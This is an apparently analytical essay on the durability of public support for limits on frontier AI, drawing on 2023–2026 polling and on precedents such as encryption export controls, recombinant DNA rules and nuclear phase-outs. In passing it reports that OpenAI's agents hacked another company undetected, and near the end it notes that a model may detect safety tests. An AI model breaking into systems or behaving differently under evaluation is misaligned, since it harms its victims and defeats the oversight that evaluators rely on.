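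Companies also keep some of the evidence to themselves. On 5 November 2026 METR, which had seen internal data from Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. METR also thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

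Still, the public knows far more about AI's failures than it did in 2023, thanks to companies' disclosures. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. But neither OpenAI nor the company its agents had hacked knew about the break-in at first. When a model misbehaves inside its developer's systems, no outside victim can discover it, so the public record probably leaves out a good deal.

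### Three years of polling

Polls that repeat the same question are the best evidence on whether people see more danger than they used to. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans in April of that year, and another 1,989 in November, how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Later surveys had 1,110 respondents (described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*) and 1,112 (YouGov, 2025). YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people about AI's effects on society.

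Other pollsters ask broader questions. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) compares people who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life with those who feel the opposite. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks opinion on whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks a similar question about people's own daily lives, and Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports earlier responses to it.

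| Share of US adults who say | Pollster | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are more concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% (June) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% | – | 31% | 39% (May) |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
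| AI's effects on society will be negative | YouGov | – | 34% (December) | 47% (June) | 46% (April) |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | Quinnipiac University Poll | – | – | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

The biggest change came just before the period in the table, when Pew's figure rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 as ChatGPT became famous. It has hardly moved since. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) notes that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. By Pew's figures, the ratio had already passed five to one in 2023.

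YouGov's question about extinction and Gallup's question about harm show a different pattern, in which concern fell and then recovered. Concern about extinction dropped by ten percentage points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, even though AI models improved enormously in those twenty months.

Familiarity with AI may have calmed some people, but the evidence is mixed. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society and 27% bad. In the December 2024 survey, however, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents.

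These percentages measure how many people are concerned, not how much harm they expect. A voter who in 2023 thought AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone, and now thinks the chance is 5%, may have answered "somewhat concerned" both times. The perceived harm averted, H, could therefore have grown a lot while the polls stayed flat.

Wording also matters a great deal. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. That is 30 points above YouGov's figure for June 2025, but YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and a potential threat is much easier to worry about. The samples differ too, because YouGov draws on volunteers while Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers. Neither question distinguishes people who think the disaster is likely from those who only think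 it would be terrible.

Roser compared only surveys of randomly chosen respondents, from Pew (3,488 people), Gallup (3,270), Ipsos (2,545), Quinnipiac (1,397) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (1,320). More people were negative than positive about AI in all five. This is strong evidence that Americans are wary of AI, but there is much less evidence that they get steadily warier as it improves.

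### After the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure in July and the executives' calls for a slowdown in September gave Americans new reasons to worry about AI, but the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives was two points lower in late September than in March. In Reuters's September poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters began asking in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points, which is more than the three-point rise.

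Polls on the pace of AI show no obvious jump either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought so at 63% in February. A May poll by YouGov (2026) put it at 71%. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported 64% in late September, from an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in which another 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The polls offered different answer options (only Pew's included "not sure"), so they can't establish a trend.

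The averages may hide a growing difference between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Later that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

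The parties disagree less about specific safeguards. *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns for AI safety, so the survey's wording may favour its cause. But if a limit became one party's policy, that party's supporters would probably defend it for a long time, and the other party might repeal the limit as soon as it won power.

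Nobody was hurt in the July incident, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to a disaster. Pollsters interviewed by the politics magazine The Argument think opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. They compare such a shift to the reaction when Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, was overturned. Earlier polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how much this would hurt Republicans at the next election.

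### Questions that mention a cost

Respondents in a few surveys had to choose between safety and speed. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development" and 9% opposed them. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a similar result from Gallup, with 80% preferring to keep safety and data security rules even if capabilities developed more slowly and 9% preferring speed.

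Support for caution is slightly lower when the question mentions other countries. In Reuters' September poll, 73% thought safe development was more important than keeping the American lead, and 23% thought the opposite. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in a Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

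These majorities are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that forgone benefits will gradually weaken a limit, because many Americans don't expect to gain from AI. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 32% expected AI to make American workers more productive and 31% expected it to make them less productive. People in the second group can support a limit without feeling that they are giving anything up.

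These questions also didn't mention what people would have to give up, which can change the answers dramatically. In a 2018 poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 57% of Americans said they would pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bills to combat climate change, but most opposed paying $10. Pollsters could do the same for AI by telling one group that a limit would lower their income by $100 a year, another that it would lower it by $1,000, and a third that it would delay a cancer treatment by five years. Until then, the polls mainly show that Americans want limits when they expect to give up little for them.

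Americans also prefer slowing AI development to stopping it. Future of Life Institute (2025), a survey by a campaign group, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers could prove AI safe. But when Quinnipiac offered four policies, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who tell pollsters they support a pause would evidently accept a slowdown instead.

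### What people are worried about

Fear of catastrophe is only one source of support for limits. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders he worried most about self-driving trucks driving the interstate around the clock. When asked to choose, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

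Worry about jobs has grown more clearly than worry about extinction. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links young people's growing concern to jobs.

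Fear of unemployment may also grow with AI's economic value, because an agent that can replace an accountant is more valuable to employers and more worrying to accountants than one that can't. People can fear for their jobs without believing in a disaster that has never happened, as they must to fear extinction.

But a ban on stronger models would not stop employers from replacing workers with existing models. Voters who supported the ban to save their jobs might lose interest when the layoffs continued, or demand a tax on automation instead. According to The Argument, voters oppose banning automation in most industries. The exceptions are software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

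Electricity is a more immediate grievance. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern about AI, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the same University of Chicago energy institute, links data centers in rural areas to rising utility costs.

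On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes are better evidence than polls because voters were turning away real investment and tax revenue. But opponents had complained mostly about utility bills, water and air pollution. A company that built its own clean power plant might win over many of those voters without making its models any safer. Local bans also leave companies free to build elsewhere.

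Distrust of AI companies could last longer, since lower electricity bills won't remove it. In September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust may help sustain a limit that those leaders oppose, but it also gives people a reason to be suspicious when the leaders propose one themselves.

Many Americans doubt that the government would do better. About 65% think it has done too little to regulate AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. But in January only 36% of voters were confident that it could regulate AI properly, RealClearPolling reports. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one. People who want a limit may therefore have no obvious party to vote for.

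### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described a pattern he thought most public problems in the United States followed. Experts know about a problem for years while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, and they assume that the country can solve the problem if it tries hard enough. Gradually they learn how much a solution would cost and which groups would have to give something up. Some are discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored. Another issue takes over the news, although the agencies and laws created in the meantime usually survive.

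Downs thought attention faded most easily when a problem hurt only a minority, when its causes benefited most people or a powerful few, and when it stopped being exciting. So far AI has seriously harmed few people and enriched powerful investors, which suggests that alarm about it will fade. New models keep AI exciting, but fewer would come out under a limit.

Downs expected concern about the environment to fade more slowly than concern about most other problems, partly because people could blame pollution on a small number of companies. Harms from AI can also be blamed on a small number of companies.

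Downs's cycle resembles the argument that forgone benefits weaken a limit, but in his account enthusiasm falls when people discover what a solution costs, even if that cost never rises. A limit on AI could therefore lose much of its support in its first year or two, long before its opportunity cost became very large.

Public concern about the environment has since been a partial exception to Downs's theory. The sociologist Riley Dunlap showed in 1991 that this concern declined during the 1970s but never disappeared, then rose to record levels by 1990. Katherine McComas and James Shanahan tested the theory on two newspapers' coverage of global warming from 1980 to 1995. Stories about the dangers of warming were more prominent while coverage was increasing, and stories about the economics of dealing with it received more attention once coverage levelled off and declined. This pattern fits the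 theory, but the study did not measure what readers believed.

Gallup has also asked Americans for decades whether they would prioritize environmental protection or economic growth. The share choosing the environment fell from 55% in 2007 to 36% in 2011, after the financial crisis, and then recovered to 65% in 2019. If concern about AI behaves similarly, a limit would be most vulnerable during a recession, including one caused by a crash in AI shares. However, the main environmental laws were still in force when support for environmental protection recovered.

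### What happened to support for COVID restrictions

The anonymous researcher in the 2023 exchange cited the COVID lockdowns as evidence that fear of a danger outweighs economic loss. YouGov's polls in Britain support this. In March 2020, 93% of Britons backed the first lockdown. Support for a second national lockdown in England was 72% that autumn, but 85% backed a third in January 2021, when hospitals were filling up again. After two lockdowns, people accepted another because they could see that the danger had returned.

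American support did not recover in the same way a year later. In Monmouth University polls, support for bringing back mask and distancing rules fell from 63% in September 2021 to 52% in January 2022, when the country was recording more infections than at any other time in the pandemic. By then, 70% agreed that COVID was here to stay and people should get on with their lives. Some of this was a sensible response to lower risk, since vaccines and a milder variant had made each infection less dangerous, but more than two thousand Americans were dying of COVID every day.

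COVID therefore gives some support to both sides of the AI dispute. Alarm can recover after it fades, but people can also get used to a danger that is still killing many of them. AI has no equivalent of the daily COVID death count, so if people relaxed, there would be less to alarm them again until something went badly wrong.

People were also more likely to keep following a rule if it disrupted their lives less. Anna Petherick and colleagues studied surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020 and found that people gradually did less physical distancing but wore masks more. Distancing kept them from their friends and sometimes their work, while wearing a mask took little effort and soon became a habit. A limit that left current AI models in use would disrupt most people's lives even less than wearing a mask did.

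## What happens once a limit is in force, with four precedents

An effective limit on frontier AI will remove some of the reasons people had for supporting it. If governments prevent stronger agents from being built, no worse break-ins will follow those of July 2026, and supporters will have to rely on memories and forecasts. Opponents' evidence will also weaken, because voters will never see the models they are going without.

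In the 1970s many British parents stopped vaccinating their children against whooping cough, although the vaccine still worked. Vaccination had made the disease so rare that few parents had seen it. When newspapers and some doctors linked the vaccine to brain damage, parents weighed that risk against an unfamiliar disease, and uptake fell from about 80% to about 30% within a few years. Large epidemics followed, and uptake recovered. Support for a limit on AI might recover in the same way after an accident, but if the accident is bad enough, people may not get the chance to restore the limit.

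A limit can fail even if the perceived forgone benefit doesn't grow. Suppose the ratio R starts at 0.5, the perceived benefit stays constant, and the perceived harm averted falls by 20% a year. R then reaches 1 after 3.1 years. If both fall by 20% a year, R stays at 0.5 and the limit survives because neither side feels strongly enough to change anything.

### What could tip the balance

People would keep finding new uses for existing models. That would reduce the forgone benefit, but it would also remind people that AI is useful and that better AI might be more so. Criminals would find new uses too. If one of them used an old model to shut down a hospital, supporters of the limit would say that a stronger model could have done worse, and opponents would say that the limit wasn't working.

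A country outside the limit could have accidents as well as cures, so it would supply evidence for both sides. The cures might influence voters in the participating countries more, because those voters could hope to get cures of their own by leaving the agreement, while staying in it would not protect them from the other country's accidents.

Meanwhile, chips and training methods would keep improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader paused, a developer with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A cap on computing power meant to hold capability constant would have to keep falling. If it started at 100, it would have to drop to about 35 after one year, 12.5 after two and 4.4 after three,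 so inspectors would soon have to look for much smaller clusters of chips.

Carlsmith thinks the rules could include this tightening from the start. He expects a large coalition of countries to be able to enforce such a cap for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. He also expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would work on them, with fewer chips for experiments.

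Progress would add up during a limit even if it slowed. Suppose chips deliver 40% more computing per dollar each year and better methods halve the computing needed every 16 months, which is half as fast as before. After three years, a developer could get about 13 times as much out of the same budget. If methods kept improving at the old rate, it could get about 60 times as much. Ending the limit would then likely bring a burst of new products and dangers, and the longer governments waited, the larger both would be.

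### Whether developers could start again

The opposite worry is that developers would have trouble restarting. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress is driven only by cheaper computing, which is steady and slow, and growing investment, which depends on momentum and market mood. A pause would end the momentum, so it "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little funding or interest. The post concludes that a moderate risk of extinction is better than never building superintelligence.

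A hypothetical example shows how much could depend on investment. If each year chips give 40% more computing per dollar and developers multiply their spending by 2.5, the computing power they use grows 3.5-fold a year, and a hundredfold increase takes less than four years. If spending stops growing after a pause, the same increase takes almost 14 years. Benefits would then be lost long after the limit ended, a loss that the earlier calculations of lags and freezes left out.

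History offers some support for this worry. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside force stopped progress and the technology later caught up quickly. It found only one, the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, and in 1963 cars with jet engines, which had been developed for aircraft, began to break records rapidly, though they did not quite reach the earlier trend. American nuclear power is a more typical case. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend, and even the industry's advocates hope only to return to 1960s costs if the rules are loosened.

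AI Impacts suggests that a ban leads investors and foreign governments to think a technology won't be the next big thing. Investors leave quickly and could return quickly, but students choose other careers and experienced researchers may not come back. A shrinking industry can also afford fewer lobbyists. If that happened in AI, a limit would become easier to keep after its first few years, although its supporters might regret permanently losing some of AI's benefits.

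A reader's reply to AI Impacts pointed out that progress in other technologies usually depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. Commenters on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* proposed warships as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the building of battleships, and the US Navy grew enormously after it lapsed, but by then the United States was at war with Japan and would have built many ships anyway. The essay's author examined the figures and judged them too unreliable to change the conclusion.

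KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is a low risk that AI development would never restart after a halt. She compares this worry to a person on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as good as its advocates believe, people are unlikely to forget about it forever.

AI companies also have more income to sustain them through a pause than they did when AI Impacts wrote its essay in 2023. Anthropic's $81 billion run rate comes from existing models, so a pause on new ones would not remove all its income, although the company would still owe money for chips. The boom could also end without a limit. *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a November survey in which a record net 38% of fund managers said companies were investing too much in AI. If investors withdraw, a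 limit adopted afterwards will destroy much less momentum.

A company can also pause in a way that makes restarting easier. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading developer stop research on stronger models and move its staff to safety research and products. The staff would stay together and could resume training if other developers did not follow.

### Encryption in the 1990s

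For most of the Cold War, the US government treated encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence for each sale. The customers were mostly governments and armies, so the rules cost American companies little. Then the internet gave banks, shops and offices a reason to want encryption. The number of internet users grew from about 10 million in 1993 to more than 350 million in 2000.

The commercially important limit was on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for exporting some products with 40-bit keys, which a personal computer of the time could crack in about a month. A 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long. But computers were improving fast, and in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, cracked a 56-bit key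 in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The unchanged 40-bit limit therefore became more of a burden each year, because the products companies could sell abroad were becoming less secure.

The government tried to make longer encryption keys acceptable by having a third party hold a spare. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* says the evidence against such schemes was overwhelming by 1997. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the Clinton administration freed 56-bit exports to nearly every country in 1998 without requiring a spare key, and in January 2000 it allowed keys of any length for most customers after a technical review.

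Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, say the US government went from refusing to compromise on encryption exports to giving in almost completely in less than a decade. They mainly credit the internet, which created demand the government could not ignore and made information harder to control. Programmers around the world were sharing encryption software for free, so no single manufacturer could stop it from spreading. Foreign companies were eager to sell whatever American companies could not. The government also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but manufacturers would not include strong encryption in it unless they could export it too.

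Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau worked for a computer company and opposed the controls, so they may be too ready to see the outcome as inevitable. They report that a bill to loosen the rules passed all five House committees with jurisdiction in 1999. But according to the Congressional Research Service, two of those committees, on intelligence and the armed services, had made the bill much more restrictive, so Congress was far from united in pushing the administration to loosen the rules.

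Criminals and foreign governments could still use encryption to hide from American eavesdroppers, but voters could not see how much the eavesdroppers had been learning, because intelligence agencies keep that secret. The administration therefore talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Its proposals came to suit the police better than the intelligence agencies, which lost some of their enthusiasm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but nobody joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. The sudden rise in fear did not bring back the limit, because businesses already depended on encryption and the public had seen no evidence that it had helped the attackers.

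### Computers, and then AI chips

The United States also restricted exports of powerful computers, partly to keep other countries from using them to design nuclear weapons. It measured their power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, exporters could sell a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to a civilian buyer in a country such as China, India or Russia. The threshold reached 28,000 in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002.

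Over those six years, the threshold doubled about every 15 months, roughly keeping pace with improvements in computers. But in the last 17 months it rose almost sevenfold, doubling every six months. By then the government was loosening the limit much faster than ordinary progress in computers required.

Officials usually justified the increases by saying that buyers could get similar machines elsewhere, but Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) were often unconvinced. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found significant limitations in the study of foreign supply behind the 1996 decision. American subsidiaries, which also had to obey US rules, were important suppliers in the foreign market. The report adds that the government had relaxed the rules before working out how countries such as India and Pakistan might use the computers militarily.

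In 1996 an American company sold powerful computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded with a law requiring the president to justify any further increase in the threshold by assessing foreign supply, possible military uses and the effect of those uses on American security. According to GAO's *Computer Export Controls*, the president's 1999 report met the first two requirements but left out the effect on security. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that another justification, seven years later, also fell short. Alarm over the sale had produced a lasting law, as Downs's account of public attention would predict, but the law did not stop the threshold from rising.

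In 2002 the administration expected systems with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to flood the market, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*, but Itanium sold poorly. The administration was right that countries could connect many small computers to get the power of a large one. Within a few years most of the world's fastest computers worked that way, so a limit on single machines prevented very little.

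The controls on AI chips for China began more strictly. In 2022 the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed just within the rules. The government banned those in 2023, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 as well, but that summer it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said China could also buy the H200, for 25% of the revenue, and a rule the next month allowed licences case by case. Nvidia's newest chips were still banned, but the H200 was better than the chips the government blocked in 2022.

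Nvidia's market value had risen from about $300 billion to roughly $5 trillion in those three years. The government's share of the revenue makes the chips' value a more obvious motive here than in the section's other cases. But officials also argued that Chinese companies would buy from Huawei, a domestic manufacturer, if they could not get Nvidia's chips, and the US was negotiating with China over trade and rare minerals at the time.

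The chip controls may have slowed China considerably without stopping it. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir takes them as proof that nobody can stop AI. He says that within a year of the controls being tightened, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. But making phone chips is much easier than making the huge number of AI chips needed to train a leading model.

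Amir also describes a limit on models themselves. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company had to switch them off for everyone to comply. Anthropic noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had worried the department. In November it put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale, so the suspension evidently did not keep its strongest models off the market for long.

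### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for toxins, might escape and infect people. The pause was voluntary and covered only certain kinds of experiment, although AI Impacts describes it as a ban on all such research. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions but keep a few experiments off limits.

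The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules in 1976. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. The rules applied only to federally funded research, but most companies followed them voluntarily. Growing more than ten litres of the altered bacteria required special permission under the rules. Ten litres was enough for research but not for making a medicine.

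The technology soon became valuable. Genentech, founded in 1976, announced in 1978 that bacteria could make human insulin. Its shares rose from $35 to as much as $88 on their first day of trading in October 1980.

Meanwhile, the danger came to look smaller. Biologists found that the weakened bacteria they used in the laboratory survived poorly outside it. In a high-security laboratory, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. The NIH relaxed its rules substantially in January 1979 and had removed most of the special restrictions by 1982. It also let drug companies use much larger tanks. AI Impacts notes that the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974.

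Patients cannot have been the main source of pressure for the 1979 changes, because American regulators did not approve the first medicine made this way until October 1982. Companies and universities could foresee the income earlier. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that commercial interests and competition between countries influenced the rules more than is recognized in the usual account, which credits reassuring evidence. She may well be right that they sped up the changes. But it is hard to believe that the NIH would have relaxed its rules that January if the mice had fallen ill, however valuable insulin was.

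This precedent also counts against the worry that a paused technology can't restart, because the field attracted more money after the pause than it ever had before. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and scientists could do much related work during it.

### Nuclear power in Germany and Japan

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 frightened West Germany, where radioactive rain fell on fields and playgrounds, but the country kept its reactors. Germany passed a law to end nuclear power only in 2002, after the Greens, a party rooted in the anti-nuclear movement, had entered the national government. The party had kept nuclear power a political issue for the 16 years in between.

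In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years, arguing that they would help keep electricity affordable and reduce carbon emissions. A few months later, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Germany's reactors were no more dangerous than before, but Merkel closed the oldest ones almost immediately, and parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022.

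That deadline arrived during the worst energy crisis in decades. Russia had cut off most of its gas, and wholesale electricity in Germany averaged about €465 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, compared with about €38 in 2019. A large reactor makes roughly 28,000 megawatt-hours a day, so the value of a day's output had risen from about €1 million to about €13 million. The government let the last three reactors run three and a half months longer, until 15 April 2023. In an ARD poll that month, 59% of Germans thought closing them was the wrong decision.

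Germany therefore kept its limit on nuclear power after the value of the electricity it gave up had risen twelvefold and a majority had turned against the limit. Closing the three reactors was easier because the electricity price had fallen to around €100 by April, the reactors had supplied only about 6% of the country's electricity, and Germany could buy power from its neighbours. But much of the reason they closed was practical. The law required them to close unless parliament changed it, the Greens were in the governing coalition, and the operators, who had spent years preparing to shut down, had ordered no new fuel.

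Japan, by contrast, kept opening reactors after Chernobyl, including more than a third of the 54 it had by 2011. But after Japan's own disaster at Fukushima, every reactor was offline by May 2012. In 2013, a new regulator set stricter safety standards that each reactor had to meet before restarting. In practice, the operator also needed local politicians to agree.

Electricity bills rose, and by one government estimate Japan spent an extra ¥3.6 trillion on imported fuel in 2013. Even so, no reactors ran from September 2013 to August 2015, and only ten had restarted by the time of the 2022 energy crisis. In polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, the crisis raised support for restarting reactors from 38% in February 2022 to 51% a year later, the first majority since the accident. The government promised to speed up restarts and passed a law that let some reactors operate for more than 60 years.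 Fourteen had restarted by the end of 2024.

Nothing happened in 2022 to make Japanese reactors safer, so the change in opinion is good evidence that people accept more danger when the benefit grows. But opinion changed more than a decade after the accident, when fear could have faded and ten reactors had restarted without disaster. The government also kept the safety reviews. In November 2024, although AI data centers were expected to increase electricity demand, the regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it.

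### Did rising value loosen the limits?

| Limit | How its value changed | What happened to the feared harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Rose steeply with the internet | Continued, mostly out of public view | Nearly all gone by 2000 |
| Computer exports | Rose as computers improved | Officials studied it too little to say | Threshold raised repeatedly |
| AI chips for China | Rose enormously after 2022 | Probably grew | Tightened, then partly loosened |
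| Recombinant DNA | Rose from about 1978 | Failed to appear | Mostly relaxed by 1982 |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Rose twelvefold in the 2022 crisis, then fell | No new accident after 2011 | Held, after a short delay |
| Nuclear power in Japan | Rose in 2011 and again in 2022 | No new accident after 2011 | Loosened reactor by reactor |

The rising value of what was restricted helped to loosen most of these limits, but it rarely seems to have been enough on its own. Encryption and computer makers could also argue that foreign companies would sell the same products, and biologists could show that their bacteria were harmless. Rising value changed public opinion most clearly in Japan in 2022. AI chips may be the clearest case of it changing a government's position, though both governments kept part of the limit.

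Foreign supply is partly a result of rising value, though. Hardly anyone outside the United States would have written commercial encryption software in 1970, when it had few customers. Once it had millions, foreign companies had a strong reason to compete. More valuable AI would likewise give countries outside an agreement more reason to build it, and their success would give those inside a reason to leave. If every country able to build frontier AI took part and inspectors could catch cheats, the foreign-supply argument that undermined the encryption and computer controls would not apply.

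Foreign supply had the opposite effect in Germany, where the ability to import electricity made it easier to do without reactors, just as access to other oil makes an embargo easier to keep. Japan has no power lines to its neighbours and had to burn expensive imported fuel. A country that honours a limit on AI while others sell stronger models could end up in either position. Buying those models would spare its citizens much of the loss, but it would also make the limit look pointless.

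The four precedents are more useful for showing how limits fail than for estimating how often they do. Famous cases are more likely than others to have ended dramatically, and human cloning, supersonic airliners or genetically modified crops might have given a different impression. The technologies in the four cases also aren't much like frontier AI. The capabilities that make AI more valuable can also make it more dangerous and help build more capable models, whereas a reactor doesn't become more dangerous when the price of electricity rises, and encryption doesn't help design stronger encryption.

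### Making a limit last

The cases help in judging the features people propose for making a limit durable, of which review dates are the most familiar. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless somebody renews it, mainly to keep an international AI authority from becoming too powerful. Sunset clauses also make a limit easier to accept at the start. But they give opponents a fixed date on which to attack the limit, and it survives only if supporters win every time.

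What happens if nobody acts may matter more than the date itself. Germany's reactors closed because closing them required no further vote. The American computer law required a review before each increase, but the president could go ahead with a weak report unless Congress passed another law to stop him. AI Impacts thinks temporary bans usually get extended, because the coalition that won the first time is still there and the industry it defeated is poorer. The Washington Naval Treaty shows that extension can't be relied on. It let members leave from the end of 1936 if they gave two years' notice, and Japan did.

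Scheduled increases would allow AI to improve at a pace governments had agreed on in advance. The computer thresholds rose often enough to keep the industry's support, and the United States still has such controls. Encryption shows how hard it can be to choose the pace. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the allowed key must grow by one bit in that time to stay equally hard to crack. A schedule set at that rate to satisfy eavesdroppers would have risen from 40 bits in 1992 to about 45 by 2000, far too few for customers, who wanted 128. AI might have the same trouble, since a schedule slow enough for safety researchers could be far too slow for companies whose rivals were not bound by it.

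An AI schedule must also account for better methods. If a cap doubled every two years while the computing needed for a given result halved every eight months, capability would grow as if computing power had risen 16-fold in those two years. The public would see only the cap's doubling, and the limit would be much looser than it looked.

Among these precedents, limits that regulators ease only on evidence of safety have the best record. The NIH relaxed its rules as experimental results came in, and Japan's regulator let some reactors restart and refused another. In both cases, regulators could respond to new evidence without abandoning the limit. Japan's limit also survived a change of government, an energy crisis and a large shift in public opinion.

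For AI, the evidence would be much harder to get. Biologists could feed the most worrying bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory. AI researchers can test a model before release, but the model may detect the test, and running the model at all could be dangerous. Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety, because a very long delay has its own risks. If the standard is impossible to meet, a conditional release amounts to a ban, and companies will put their effort into getting rid of it.

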